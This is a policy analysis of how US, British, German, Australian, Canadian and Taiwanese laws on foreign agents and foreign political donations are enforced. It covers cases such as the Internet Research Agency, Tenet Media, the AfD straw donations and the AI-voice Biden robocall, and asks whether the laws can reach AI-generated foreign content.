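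The registration requirement has several exemptions, including ones for private trade, legal representation and many lobbyists who register under a separate law. In the Justice Department's advisory opinions, whether someone must register often depends on a link to a foreign government. Mayer Brown's *FARA Enforcement in 2025* describes two opinions from late 2024. A film company 20% owned by a foreign ambassador did not have to register, because it was a commercial business and would not promote a foreign government. The American subsidiary of a foreign state broadcaster had to register even though it promised to offer only cultural and educational programs.

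An agent registered under FARA files its contract with the principal and reports its payments and activities every six months. It must also label its material with a conspicuous statement identifying itself and the principal. A deepfake shown on behalf of a foreign principal could need both this statement and an AI label, because the AI label would disclose how the video was made but not for whom it is being shown.

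A violation is a crime only if it is willful, meaning roughly that the agent knew the conduct was unlawful. The maximum sentence is five years in prison, or six months for lesser offenses such as omitting the label. Prosecutors first charged Pierre Girgis, a dual US-Egyptian citizen, with a more serious crime, but in 2024 he pleaded guilty to the labeling offense.

If prosecutors cannot prove willfulness, the government can only sue for an injunction, because the Act has no civil fines. King & Spalding's *Trump's DOJ Rolls Back Enforcement of the Foreign Agents Registration Act* (2025) reports that a court ruling has narrowed even that remedy. The Justice Department had sued the casino developer Steve Wynn to make him register for work that it said he had done for China. In 2024 a federal appeals court in Washington ruled that the government cannot compel registration once the relationship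 is over. Under that ruling, if a firm placed deepfakes until election day and then ended its contract, the government could enforce the Act against it only through criminal charges.

The Department does not always sue when it could. In 2020 it told AJ+, an American affiliate of the broadcaster Al Jazeera, to register within 30 days. FARA.us reported that more than five years later, AJ+ had not registered and the Department had not sued.

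### Sections 951 and 219

Prosecutors can choose between two related crimes. Section 951 of title 18 of the US Code makes it a crime to act in the United States as an agent of a foreign government without first notifying the Attorney General. Registration under FARA counts as notice. Section 951 covers any kind of activity, so many of its cases involve spying or the harassment of dissidents, but it does not cover agents of private companies or individuals. The maximum sentence is ten years, and courts have generally not required prosecutors to prove willfulness.

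Section 219 bars public officials from doing work that would require them to register under FARA, even if they do register. The maximum sentence is two years.

### The Internet Research Agency and Concord

In February 2018 Robert Mueller, the special counsel investigating Russian interference in the 2016 election, charged 13 Russians and three Russian companies. One of the companies, the Internet Research Agency in St. Petersburg, employed hundreds of people, many of whom posed as Americans on social media. According to the indictment, its money came from Concord Management and Consulting and Concord Catering, which the businessman Yevgeny Prigozhin controlled. By September 2016 the monthly budget exceeded $1.25 million, although some of that paid for work aimed at Russia and other countries. Prosecutors alleged that Concord moved the money through about 14 bank accounts in its affiliates'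 names and described it as payment for software support.

The agency still needed resources from inside the United States. Two employees traveled there in 2014 to gather material. Others used stolen American identities to open payment accounts and recruited unwitting Americans to hold rallies. They paid one person to build a cage on a flatbed truck and another to dress as Hillary Clinton in a prison uniform.

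The main charge was conspiracy to defraud the United States, which includes agreeing to obstruct a federal agency by deceit. Prosecutors alleged that the defendants conspired to obstruct the Federal Election Commission, the Justice Department, which registers foreign agents, and the State Department, which issues visas. In November 2018, Judge Dabney Friedrich held that prosecutors could bring this charge without alleging a violation of FARA or election law. This allowed them to avoid the question of which Russians had a duty to register.

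All the defendants were outside American reach, but in spring 2018 American lawyers appeared for Concord Management and pleaded not guilty. Because Concord was a company, it could do this without putting anyone at risk of arrest, and it gained a defendant's right to see the prosecution's evidence. In January 2019 prosecutors told the court that someone claiming to have hacked the special counsel had posted altered versions of some of the less sensitive files they had given the defense.

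Prosecutors dropped the charges against both Concord companies in March 2020, three weeks before the trial. They argued that Concord was using the case to learn how the United States detects interference, while ignoring subpoenas and submitting a misleading declaration from Prigozhin. A decision about classified material had also limited the evidence they could use. A conviction would have achieved little, since Concord had no presence in the United States and could refuse to pay a fine.

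The charges against the Internet Research Agency and the 13 Russians remained, but none of them has stood trial, and Prigozhin died in a plane crash in 2023. A court did sentence Richard Pinedo, a Californian, to six months in prison and six months of home confinement. He had sold bank account numbers online, apparently without knowing that some buyers were Russian operatives.

Investigators had identified who was responsible in unusual detail, down to individual employees and payments. This information helped the public and the platforms, but it gave prosecutors no power over the sponsor. Once Concord hired lawyers, a trial threatened to harm the government more than the defendant.

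### Tenet Media

Before the 2024 election, RT, the Russian state broadcaster, allegedly paid Americans who already had audiences. The Department of Justice's *Recent Cases* puts the sum at nearly $10 million. According to the September 2024 indictment, RT sent the money to shell companies in countries including Turkey, the United Arab Emirates and Mauritius, which then wired it to Tenet Media, a company in Tennessee. Notes on some of the transfers described them as payments for electronics. Tenet then paid the production companies of well-known conservative commentators.

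Hacking But Legal's *Paid, Hidden, and Legal* describes one contract that offered $400,000 a month for four videos a week, or about $23,000 a video, plus a $100,000 signing bonus. Tenet's founders told the commentators that the money came from Eduard Grigoriann, a European financier who did not exist. In private, according to the indictment, the founders called their investors "the Russians". The company posted about 2,000 videos, which drew more than 16 million views on YouTube, and none disclosed a Russian connection.

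Two RT employees, Kostiantyn Kalashnikov and Elena Afanasyeva, allegedly helped run the operation under false identities. After gunmen attacked a Moscow concert hall in March 2024, Afanasyeva allegedly asked Tenet to blame Ukraine and the United States. Such requests are evidence of an agency relationship, which funding alone might not prove.

Prosecutors charged Kalashnikov and Afanasyeva with FARA and money-laundering offenses. According to Hacking But Legal, both were still in Moscow in 2026, and nobody in the United States faced charges. Prosecutors said the commentators were victims of the deception, as PBS News' *Well-known right-wing influencers duped to work for covert Russian operation* (2024) reported, and someone who doesn't know about the foreign principal cannot willfully fail to register. The lack of charges against the founders is harder to explain, given what they allegedly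 said in private. FARA has a five-year limitation period, so charges over Tenet's work in 2023 and 2024 would remain possible until 2028 or 2029.

The indictment led Tenet to shut down within days and YouTube to remove its channel, two months before the election. But by then Tenet had been publishing videos for nearly a year, and RT lost only money it had already spent.

### How often prosecutors have used the Act

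According to FARA.us, prosecutors brought 19 criminal cases against 61 people and organizations in the Second World War era, and another 12 cases by 1966. Congress then rewrote the Act to focus on lobbying and political influence. Prosecutors brought only seven criminal cases under it between 1966 and 2016, according to King & Spalding. The unit in charge spent most of its time identifying possible violations and writing letters urging people to register.

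The Department's Inspector General criticized this record in a 2016 audit and recommended a comprehensive enforcement strategy. Mueller's investigation probably mattered at least as much. Four FARA-related cases produced guilty pleas in 2018, including that of Paul Manafort, a former chairman of Donald Trump's campaign who had worked for Ukraine's government. The Department declared the Act an enforcement priority in 2019. FARA.us lists 12 cases resolved since then, compared with 10 in the previous 31 years. Three of the 12 were brought under section 219.

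In February 2025, on her first day as Attorney General, Pam Bondi issued a memo limiting criminal charges under FARA and section 951 to conduct "similar to more traditional espionage by foreign government actors". The memo also told the FARA unit to concentrate on civil enforcement and guidance, and closed the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force. King & Spalding point out that influence operations put information into a country, whereas spies take it out. Read literally, the memo would rule out another Tenet case. It would also protect agents of private foreign sponsors from criminal charges, and the civil enforcement it recommends carries no fines.

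Danilewitz, Chakravarty and colleagues, in *The Foreign Agents Registration Act*, compare the memo to a return to the years before 2016, although they find that registrations held steady or rose in 2025. Four pending prosecutions show how differently the Department has applied it:

- Linda Sun, a former aide to two New York governors, allegedly served China by influencing whom state officials met and what they said. Jurors deadlocked on every count in December 2025, and prosecutors said they would retry the case.
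- Henry Cuellar, a Texas congressman, faced section 219 charges over alleged bribes from an Azerbaijani state oil company. Prosecutors cited the memo when they asked a judge to dismiss those charges, and the judge did so in August 2025. President Trump later pardoned Cuellar before a trial on the remaining counts.
- David Rivera, a former Florida congressman, had a $50 million contract with a subsidiary of Venezuela's state oil company. In May 2026, after a five-week trial, a jury convicted Rivera and an associate, Esther Nuhfer, of failing to register and of money laundering. Rivera also faces a separate indictment over work for a Venezuelan businessman.
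- Sue Mi Terry, a former CIA analyst, allegedly wrote and spoke for South Korean intelligence in return for luxury goods and funding. Prosecutors agreed in October 2026 to drop the case after 12 months if she observes limits on travel and contacts, according to The Korea Times' *US to drop S. Korea intelligence case against ex-CIA analyst* (2026). Terry acknowledged accepting gifts and helping South Korean officers but admitted no wrongdoing. The trial was two weeks away, Korea Pro's *Sue Mi Terry deal limits scrutiny of South Korean intelligence in Washington* (2026) notes.

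Mayer Brown concludes that the Department has redirected enforcement without halting it, and that Cuellar's case may reflect the administration's attitude to elected officials more than its approach to FARA. Rivera's conviction fits the first claim, since his case concerned paid lobbying and had little to do with espionage. But prosecutors indicted him in 2022, so the verdict is weak evidence that they would bring such a case today.

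Prosecutors still regularly use Section 951. In 2026 a former mayor named Wang pleaded guilty under it, admitting that a website had carried content from the Chinese government without disclosing the source, according to Mondaq. In November a grand jury charged a Russian national over alleged surveillance connected with a Silicon Valley technology and defense company, according to the Department of Justice's *Russian National Indicted for Acting as a Foreign Agent of Russia* (2026).

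### Who stood trial

| Defendants | Main charge | Within US reach? | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Internet Research Agency and 13 Russians | Conspiracy to defraud the US | No | No trial |
| Concord companies | Conspiracy to defraud the US | No, though one sent lawyers | Charges dropped, 2020 |
| Kalashnikov and Afanasyeva (RT) | FARA | No | No trial |
| Aleksandr Ionov and two Russian intelligence officers | Section 951 | No | Fugitives |
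| Omali Yeshitela and three other Americans | Section 951 conspiracy | Yes | Convicted, 2024; probation |
| Thomas Barrack | Section 951 | Yes | Acquitted, 2022 |
| Bijan Rafiekian | Section 951 and FARA conspiracy | Yes | Convicted, 2019; new trial ordered; charges dropped, 2023 |
| Barry Bennett and Douglas Watts | FARA | Yes | Deferred prosecution, 2024; fines of $100,000 and $25,000 |
| Linda Sun | FARA | Yes | Mistrial, 2025; retrial planned |
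| Henry Cuellar | Section 219 | Yes | Charges dropped, 2025 |
| David Rivera and Esther Nuhfer | FARA | Yes | Convicted, 2026 |
| Sue Mi Terry | FARA | Yes | Deferred prosecution, 2026 |

These cases were chosen for their prominence, not at random, so the proportions mean little, but none of the defendants abroad has faced a jury. Those within reach of US authorities did much better than one might expect. Pras Michel's 14-year sentence, which also covered campaign finance crimes, is far from typical. In the expected penalty formula, P(penalised) is well below 1 even when the state can find the defendant, partly because a jury has to infer an agreement that both sides had reasons to hide.

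The Yeshitela case involved both Russians and Americans. Ionov, working with two Russian intelligence officers, allegedly recruited members of American political groups and secretly funded a candidate for local office in St. Petersburg, Florida, in 2019. Ionov and the officers remain in Russia. The four Americans received three years' probation and 300 hours of community service, and an appeals court upheld their convictions in August 2026. The Militant's *US court upholds 'Foreign Agents Registration' law conviction* (2026) makes the common mistake of calling this a FARA case. The Americans were convicted of conspiracy to violate section 951, and the jury acquitted them of actually acting as Russian agents.

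Being abroad protects defendants only while they stay there. Customs officers encountered one Chinese citizen at Detroit's airport in September 2026, and by December a grand jury had charged her with acting as a foreign agent, according to the Department of Justice's *Chinese 'Businesswoman' Indicted on Charges of Acting as a Foreign Agent* (2026).

### The September 2026 notice and the overreach objection

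On 16 September 2026 the Justice Department issued a public notice about the penalties for unregistered foreign agents. The Department acknowledged First Amendment rights but warned that both citizens and foreigners could face prosecution. In *DOJ Reminds Public of Penalties for Unregistered Foreign Agents* (2026), the law firm Wiley Rein quotes the Department's position that disclosure helps to stop foreign governments from using hidden agents and covert funding to influence public debate illegally. The firm thought the notice might signal more enforcement after a quiet year.

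Critics objected to a passage that listed public demonstrations among activities that could further a foreign power's "propaganda or other goals". The People's Forum, a left-wing group in New York, argued that the Department was preparing to investigate people because their views on Iran or Cuba matched those of a foreign government. Its statement, reposted as *The First Amendment belongs to the people, not to the U.S. government* (2026), notes that House Republicans had subpoenaed the group's communications and financial records weeks earlier.

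*Feds Target AI Critics As "Foreign Agents"* (Klippenstein, 2026) connects the notice to opponents of AI data centers. Two days before the notice appeared, President Trump posted that there was a "SICK conspiracy" against AI that pleased only China. In June, Senator Tom Cotton had asked the Department to investigate foreign influence on the data center debate and complained that nobody in the network he described had faced FARA charges. The notice does not mention any particular protest, so the connection is plausible but unproven.

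In the passage that Wiley Rein quotes, the duty to notify the government applies to a person who acts "as an agent" of a foreign principal or government. Klippenstein overstates this duty by extending it to anyone who furthers a foreign power's goals. A protester who happens to agree with Beijing has no such duty. The requirement that a person act as an agent has protected unpopular defendants before. In 1951 prosecutors charged W. E. B. Du Bois and other officers of the Peace Information Center, which campaigned against nuclear weapons, with failing to register. The judge acquitted them because the government had not shown that they acted for a foreign principal.

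But Du Bois won only after an indictment and a trial, and subpoenas can burden a small group even if no charges follow. The critics have a stronger argument in the order of events. The February 2025 memo discouraged prosecutions of foreign influence operations. That September, a presidential memorandum on political violence directed investigators to pursue FARA charges against nongovernmental organizations and Americans with close foreign ties. Hacking But Legal argues that the administration narrowed the law's use against future operations like Tenet and aimed it at its own opponents. The Rivera and Wang cases show that the claim about narrowing is too strong. The claim about opponents is a reasonable concern, because a statute this broad leaves prosecutors to choose among many possible targets, and the memorandum steers that choice.

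### When there is no agent in the country

FARA and section 951 both apply only when someone acts in the United States, and past operations usually needed such a person. The Internet Research Agency used Americans to hold its rallies, and RT's payments to Tenet came to about 60 cents for each YouTube view. Someone in Moscow can now use a generative model to produce idiomatic English and a convincing American face and voice for almost nothing. If the sponsor, the content's maker and the people running the accounts all stay abroad, nobody has to register.

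An American company probably doesn't become a foreign agent just because the maker of the content uses its AI tool. The company sells the same service to everyone and would not normally know who the sponsor was, so prosecutors would struggle to prove a willful violation. They could instead charge the people abroad with conspiracy to defraud the United States, as Mueller did, but would face the same difficulty bringing them to trial.

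Some of an agent's work is harder to automate. Tenet's commentators had spent years building audiences that trusted them, while a synthetic presenter starts without an audience. Rivera's client was paying for access to members of Congress and the White House. Sponsors who want a trusted voice or political access will still have to hire Americans, whose bank records and messages prosecutors can obtain. FARA is therefore likely to remain useful when foreign sponsors pay for credibility or access, but it does not cover anonymous AI content posted from abroad.

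## Foreign donation and foreign-influence laws outside the United States

Deadlocks and vacancies have often kept the FEC from acting. Britain, Germany, Australia and Taiwan have laws with similar aims, and none makes enforcement depend on a cross-party vote. If hidden sponsors also escape enforcement in those countries, the FEC's design cannot be the main reason they escape it in the United States.

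### Britain: a lawful donor with foreign money

Britain restricts foreign political donations by listing who may give. Under the Political Parties, Elections and Referendums Act 2000, a party may accept a donation of more than £500 only from a "permissible donor". Individuals qualify if they are on a UK electoral register, which British citizens living abroad can join. A company qualifies if it is incorporated in the UK and carries on business there. The party has 30 days to check the donor and return any donation that isn't allowed.

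Under this test, it does not matter who owns the company or where its money came from. Bearwood Corporate Services, a British company associated with the Conservative peer Lord Ashcroft, gave the Conservatives £5.1 million that had originated with a company in Belize. The Electoral Commission, which regulates political finance, concluded in 2010 that the donations were lawful because Bearwood did business in Britain. The US commissioners who deadlocked over American Ethane could not agree whether an owner's investment becomes the company's own money to donate, but in Britain it generally does.

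Under UK law, a company that forwards someone else's donation has to name that person, and disguising an impermissible donor is a crime. But proving that a donor was disguised is much harder than suspecting it. In 2018 the Electoral Commission suspected that the businessman Arron Banks was not the true source of £8 million behind pro-Brexit campaigning. It referred the matter to the National Crime Agency, which found no evidence of any offence. Banks had borrowed from a company on the Isle of Man, which is outside the UK, and the agency concluded that he was entitled to do so because he owned the company.

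The UK Electoral Commission, unlike the FEC, can impose fines without going to court, but it must first be satisfied beyond reasonable doubt that an offence was committed. The maximum fine has been £20,000 per offence, which is 0.4% of what Bearwood gave. In 2025 the government proposed raising it to £500,000.

Foreigners who campaign independently rather than donate to a party face a separate limit. Since the Elections Act 2022, most overseas groups may spend no more than £700 on campaigning in the period before a general election. The company in B would exceed that limit by spending $40,000 on ads. If it commissioned a few cheap AI videos and posted them for free, it might stay under the limit.

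### Britain's register and the 2026 bill

The Foreign Influence Registration Scheme, in force since 1 July 2025, is the British counterpart of FARA. Under its political tier, anyone whom a foreign power, such as a government or ruling party, directs to influence British politics must register within 28 days or face up to two years in prison. A stricter tier covers nearly all activity for listed states, initially Russia and Iran, and carries up to five years. If the company in B were acting for itself, a London agency placing its deepfake would not have to register, because the political tier applies only when the principal is a foreign power. FARA would probably require an American agency to register in the same situation. The scheme is seventeen months old, so a lack of prosecutions would not mean much.

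Prosecutors relied on bribery law in the best-known recent case. In November 2025 a court sentenced Nathan Gill, a former member of the European Parliament who had led Reform UK in Wales, to ten and a half years in prison for taking money to make pro-Russian statements. Police had stopped Gill at Manchester Airport in 2021 and found incriminating messages on his phone. Oleg Voloshyn, the former Ukrainian politician who paid him, was abroad and did not stand trial.

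The following month the government commissioned Philip Rycroft, a former senior civil servant, to review foreign financial interference. Reed (2026), in *Report from the Independent Review into Countering Foreign Financial Influence and Interference*, cited Gill's sentence as a reason for asking whether Britain's "firewall is enough". Much of the resulting reform is in the Representation of the People Bill, which passed the Commons in September 2026 by 411 votes to 102, according to Kieran (2026), in *Is anybody gonna find out?*

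A clause in Hansard's *Representation of the People Bill* (2026) would treat every donation in cryptoassets as if it came from an impermissible donor. A party would have to refuse the donation whoever sent it, so it would not need to trace the money. The government also plans to cap donations from voters living abroad at £100,000 and to apply the same limit to people arriving from overseas for their first year, according to Morning Star's *Government to tighten political donation rules*.

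Caps on donations by individuals will make companies a more attractive route for foreign money, so the rule for companies matters most. In its 2025 strategy, the government proposed requiring a company to show it had earned enough in the UK or Ireland to cover its donation, and in July 2026 ministers announced further measures against front companies. How well the earnings requirement works will depend partly on how the law measures earnings. A foreign owner who wanted to move £1 million through a British subsidiary could meet a revenue test at almost no cost, by having the subsidiary buy goods from the owner and sell them back at the same price until its turnover reached £1 million. To meet a test of profit after tax, the owner would have to overpay the subsidiary by about £1.33 million, because corporation tax would take a quarter of it. A determined owner could afford that, but the overpayment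 would show up in the accounts.

By late November the bill had reached committee stage in the House of Lords, and the government had tabled almost 300 amendments. *Loose ends* (Kambo, 2026) reports that the Electoral Commission's chief executive, Vijay Rangarajan, welcomed the bill but told MPs that "several things should be strengthened" in its political finance provisions. Rangarajan also worried that the time for training parties and volunteers was "tight". Volunteer treasurers will have to apply a five-page amendment on declarations by overseas voters.

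The day after the Commons vote, Channel 4 News broadcast undercover footage in which James Orr, Reform UK's head of policy, called the Electoral Commission "so dumb and ineffective" and asked, "Is anybody gonna find out?" Kieran reports that Orr stepped down pending an internal investigation, and that the party's leader, Nigel Farage, said the party had broken no law and dismissed the aides' recorded remarks as pub talk. The remarks do not prove an offence, but the Commission's maximum fine of £20,000 per offence is a weak deterrent.

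### Germany: triple penalties for the party

German parties may accept donations from EU citizens wherever they live, and from companies that are based in the EU or mostly owned by EU citizens. They may not accept more than €500 from a donor they cannot identify, or money that is recognizably someone else's. A party that breaks these rules owes three times the donation, unless it promptly hands the money to the president of the Bundestag, the federal parliament. The president sets the penalty by administrative order, without a vote, and the party can challenge it in court.

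A donor's citizenship is not always easy to check. In September 2026 the far-right party Alternative for Germany (AfD) received €50,000 from Nicholas Galea, a software entrepreneur from Cyprus, according to abgeordnetenwatch's *Herkunft, unklar*. The German commercial register lists Galea as British, which would rule out the donation. But Galea mentioned having other passports, including one from an EU country that would make the donation lawful.

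In the first of the AfD's straw-donor cases, a Swiss public relations firm, Goal AG, supplied free posters, flyers and newspaper ads for Jörg Meuthen's campaign in the 2016 state election in Baden-Württemberg. DW's *AfD faces heavy fine for illegal financing* (2020) reported that the Bundestag valued the work at €89,800 and charged the party three times that, €269,400, and that a Berlin court upheld the penalty in January 2020. This case is the closest of the three to AI content, because the party received finished campaign material rather than money. By the same reasoning, a party that accepted a deepfake from a foreign agency could owe three times its value. But for a $1,500 deepfake that would be only $4,500, and if an anonymous account posted the video online, no party would have accepted anything.

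The next case concerned Alice Weidel, the AfD's lead candidate in 2017 and now its co-leader. Between July and September that year, two Swiss companies made 17 payments totaling €132,005.52 to the party's branch on Lake Constance, nearly all of them for 9,000 Swiss francs. Each carried the note "campaign donation Alice Weidel social media". After the eighth payment, the branch treasurer emailed a superior to ask whether money from a Swiss patron had to be reported, and was told that money passing through the branch account was an ordinary donation.

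The treasurer returned 16 of the 17 payments in April 2018, seven months after the last one arrived. Journalists reported the donations that November, and the Bundestag's administration opened a case the next day. A director of the Swiss companies then supplied a list of 14 supposed donors. The listed amounts total 134,000 francs, but the companies had paid 150,000. Several of the people named told police that the money was not theirs and that someone had promised them €1,000 to say it was. The director later said a friend, a wealthy German businessman, had provided the money and did not want to be named as the donor.

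The AfD argued that these were gifts to Weidel personally, which the party rules do not cover. The Bundestag's president replied that nobody could rely on the wishes of an unknown donor, and that the money had gone into a party account and paid bills addressed to the party. The regional appeal court upheld the penalty of €396,016.56 more than five years after the payments, in OVG Berlin-Brandenburg's *Zur Abgrenzung einer den Spendenannahmeverboten unterliegenden Spende „an die Partei“* (2023). The party had to pay three times the sum it had received, even though it had sent most of the money back and the Swiss companies had recovered about €124,000. Prosecutors also investigated Weidel but dropped the case. Hacked AfD emails suggest that she may have known more than she has publicly admitted, according to Berliner Morgenpost's *Illegale Parteispenden* (2026).

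### The Austrian poster donation

The largest case arose before the federal election of February 2025. Gerhard Dingler, a former manager of the Austrian Freedom Party in the state of Vorarlberg, paid for AfD posters worth €2.35 million. Reporters at *Der Spiegel*, *Der Standard* and the broadcaster ZDF found evidence that Henning Conle, a German-Swiss property investor, had given Dingler €2.6 million to pay for them. Conle is also suspected of having financed Weidel's 2017 campaign (Rauch 2026, *AfD kämpft weiter um Millionenspende aus Vorarlberg*).

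Dingler's bank had noticed the money. He showed the bank a deed of gift from Conle and said he needed the funds for an investment project. The bank was not convinced and filed a suspected money-laundering report with the Austrian authorities.

The Bundestag concluded that Dingler was a straw donor. The AfD paid it €2.35 million as a precaution, which avoided a penalty of up to €7.05 million, and then sued to get the money back. The party lost in a Berlin administrative court in May 2026, and an appeal was still pending in August. The rule has therefore cost the party the value of the posters, but only after they had been used in the election.

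Austrian prosecutors investigated Dingler and dropped the case. Rauch explains that it wasn't money laundering, because the money did not come from a crime. It wasn't forgery either, because Conle really had issued the deed. Using a straw donor for a German party breaks German law but is not in itself a crime in Austria. That difference prevented a prosecution in Austria even though the two countries are neighboring EU democracies that get along well. D's extradition request to A in the invented case could fail for the same reason.

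Germany could not easily have punished the donors even if both had lived in Berlin, because its party law penalizes parties, and people within them who disguise a donation's source or size, but provides almost nothing against the straw donor or the person behind him. As a German citizen, Conle could also have given to the AfD openly. If the suspicions are correct, both donations were illegal because of concealment, as in the W Spann case, and not because the money was foreign.

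### Australia: a register with few consequences

Australia's Foreign Influence Transparency Scheme took effect in December 2018 and borrows heavily from FARA. People who lobby or try to influence the public for a foreign principal have 14 days to register, and deliberately failing to do so can mean up to five years in prison. The principal must be a foreign government, a political organization, or a company or individual with government ties. A private company without those ties does not count, so Australia would have the same gap as the UK.

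The people who registered tended to be those with the least to hide. Kevin Rudd, a former prime minister, listed his interviews with state-funded broadcasters such as the BBC and complained about having to. In the best-known attempt at enforcement, the Attorney-General's Department demanded documents in 2019 from LibertyWorks, a libertarian group that had openly organized a conference with the American Conservative Union. LibertyWorks refused and challenged the law. The High Court upheld the registration duty in 2021, but nobody faced charges.

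Australia's registration scheme had produced no prosecutions by March 2024, when a parliamentary committee reported that it had fallen well short of its purpose and needed substantial reform. This is the most useful finding about registration from the four countries, because Australia had no deadlocked commission to explain the failure, and its highest court had upheld the law. The scheme still depended on covert agents identifying themselves, or on officials proving an arrangement that both sides denied.

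Australian authorities have had more success with the separate crime of foreign interference, which does not depend on a register. In 2023 a jury convicted Di Sanh Duong, a Melbourne businessman, of planning to influence a federal minister on behalf of the Chinese Communist Party through a hospital donation of about A$37,000. Intelligence officers and police had been watching him. Duong received two years and nine months in prison. His conviction was the first under the foreign interference law, which Parliament passed alongside the register. The contrast between that law and the register resembles the one between section 951 and FARA.

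Australia banned most foreign political donations from 2019, but a company incorporated in Australia generally does not count as a foreign donor. A foreign sponsor could therefore try to donate through an Australian company, a method Britain is now trying to block in its own elections.

Canada has the newest register. It opened on 4 August 2026 under an independent commissioner who can impose large fines, according to Global News' *Canada’s foreign influence registry is now active. Here’s how it works*. People with existing arrangements had until 3 October to file. Bronskill (2026) reported in *Foreign influence commissioner expects registration to increase as awareness grows* that three days after the deadline, the commissioner, Anton Boegman, told MPs it was too early to judge compliance.

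### Taiwan: prison for people acting on Beijing's instructions

Taiwan's Anti-Infiltration Act, in force since January 2020, makes it a crime to donate, campaign or lobby on the instructions or with the funding of an "infiltration source", which in practice means the Chinese state, the Communist Party and bodies they control. The maximum penalty is five years in prison and a fine of NT$10 million (roughly US$300,000). The act does not require anyone to register. A Taiwanese agency that spread a deepfake of a candidate on Beijing's orders could break this law even if the video were labeled.

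Cases from Taiwan's 2024 elections have led to prison sentences. In July 2026 the Supreme Court upheld a term of two years and eight months for Ma Chih-wei, an independent legislative candidate who had accepted Chinese funding, according to Focus Taiwan's *Supreme Court upholds ex-legislative candidate's Anti-Infiltration Act conviction* (2026). The next month a court sentenced Xu Chunying, who was born in China and is married to a Taiwanese citizen, to seven years. It found that Xu had campaigned for the Taiwan People's Party's presidential ticket on Beijing's instructions, among other offences, according to Focus Taiwan's *Chinese spouse convicted of aiding TPP, Ko campaign on Beijing's orders* (2026). Seven years is more than the Anti-Infiltration Act allows for one offence, so the other charges must have added to the sentence.

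Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan Supreme Court upholds 8-year sentence for pro-China organizer* (2026) reports an even longer sentence in a case that did not concern an election. Zhou Manzhi, the head of an advocacy group for marriage immigrants, was convicted of building organizations in Taiwan under China's direction. Taiwanese prosecutors normally bring such charges under the National Security Act.

Before the 2024 election, prosecutors also pursued people who had organized cheap group tours of China, some of them neighborhood officials. Several were acquitted. Judges did not accept a subsidized hotel, or a dinner at which a Chinese official praised a candidate, as proof that the organizer was following instructions or had tried to buy votes. Ma's case was simpler because a candidate had taken money. Where the only evidence is hospitality and shared opinions, Taiwanese judges face the same problem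 as the American jurors who acquitted Thomas Barrack. The problem would be worse with AI content, because a Taiwanese account that reposts a Chinese-made video may belong to someone who just agrees with it.

### Who found the cases and who was punished

| Case | How it came to light | Who bore the penalty | What happened to the sponsor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bearwood, Britain | Complaint by an MP | Nobody; the donations were lawful | Not applicable |
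| Nathan Gill, Britain | Police stop at an airport | The politician: 10.5 years in prison | No trial in Britain |
| Goal AG, Germany | Press | The party: €269,400 | No penalty |
| Weidel donations, Germany | Press | The party: €396,017 | No penalty; most of the money went back |
| AfD posters, Germany | Bank report and press | The party: €2.35 million surrendered, appeal pending in August 2026 | No penalty |
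| Di Sanh Duong, Australia | Intelligence and police | The intermediary: 2 years 9 months | No penalty |
| Ma Chih-wei, Taiwan | State investigators | The candidate: 2 years 8 months | No penalty |
| Xu Chunying, Taiwan | State investigators | The intermediary: 7 years, including other offences | No penalty |

No election regulator discovered any of these prominent cases alone. Regulators see a donor's name and an amount, and a skilled intermediary makes both look ordinary. Journalists found the German cases that began with suspicious names in party accounts or on invoices. Police and intelligence services found the cases that depended on private conversations, using powers that election regulators lack and probably should not have.

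The Austrian bank is the most interesting of these sources because it asked about the money before anyone had complained. Anti-money-laundering rules require banks to ask where large sums come from, but British law does not require a party to ask a company where its donation comes from. Governments could narrow this gap by giving election regulators access to banks' anti-money-laundering reports. That access would help with large donations and expensive advertising campaigns, but rarely with cheap AI content, because a bank that queries a €2.6 million gift has no reason to query a $1,500 payment to a freelancer.

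The German system solves one problem with American penalties. It charges the party 300% of the donation, compared with 14% to 56% in the American civil cases that ended in a penalty. One official can impose the penalty, and a party can't move abroad to avoid paying it. If the company in B gave its deepfake to a German party, that party would have a strong reason to ask who was behind it, at least if the video were expensive.

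None of the four countries has shown that it can punish the sponsor. Chinese officials and Voloshyn are hard to punish because they are abroad, but the suspected donor in the German cases is a German citizen with well-known property holdings. The German legislature chose to penalize only the recipient. It could easily reverse that choice, and a penalty for anyone who knowingly funds a straw donor would at least reach sponsors with assets in the country. Section 30122 of the US Code already contains such a penalty, regardless of how the FEC enforces it.

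## Enforcing AI content rules against the people who make the content

The sponsors in the cases so far mostly escaped because they were abroad or hidden, or because the law penalized somebody else. None of this protected Steve Kramer, a political consultant from New Orleans. In January 2024, he sent thousands of New Hampshire voters a phone call in a cloned version of President Biden's voice. Within six weeks, investigators had traced the calls and Kramer had publicly admitted to them. His case shows how much the law can do to people who make such content when they are identified and within its reach.

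### How investigators traced the robocall

Kramer wrote the script himself, according to the *Forfeiture Order* (2024) of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telephone companies. The message urged Democrats to skip Tuesday's primary and "save your vote for the November election". A street magician Kramer knew made the recording with software from ElevenLabs, and Kramer's father paid the magician $150. Kramer then looked up a committee that was promoting a write-in vote for Biden, found its treasurer's phone number in a campaign finance filing, and had the calls display that number as the caller ID. On the evening of Sunday 21 January, a calling firm placed 9,581 calls in about an hour.

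Kramer told the magician that nobody could trace the call because he had "spoofed" it, meaning that he had falsified the caller ID. He was wrong about this. The displayed number is only what the caller supplies, but each phone company also records which company handed it the call. An industry body, the Industry Traceback Group, follows those records backward from one company to the next. In this case the chain was short:

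1. The Traceback Group identified Lingo Telecom as the first carrier to put many of the calls on the network.
2. Lingo named Life Corporation as the company that had sent it the calls.
3. Life answered that Voice Broadcasting, a firm under the same ownership, had used its equipment.
4. Voice Broadcasting's client was Kramer, who had emailed it the recording and the list of voters.

The Traceback Group answered the FCC's subpoena ten days after the calls, and Life answered a week later. On 6 February the FCC ordered Lingo to stop carrying illegal robocalls. It also told all American carriers they could refuse all of Lingo's traffic if Lingo did not act within 48 hours. The magician went public on 23 February, and Kramer accepted responsibility three days later.

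This method depends on records of which carrier handed over each call, and social media has no equivalent. Anyone can download a video and repost it from a new account, and there may be no record connecting the copy to the original. The method is also weaker when calls come from abroad. If a foreign carrier had handed the calls to Lingo, the FCC would next have needed information from a company that it cannot easily compel to reply.

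### Which penalties took effect

The FCC fined Kramer $6 million in September 2024 for the false caller ID. It started from $1,000 a call, doubled that because the conduct was deliberate and harmful, and multiplied by the 3,000 calls its staff had verified. The law firm Cooley (2024) points out that neither this fine nor the one proposed for Lingo was based on the AI voice.

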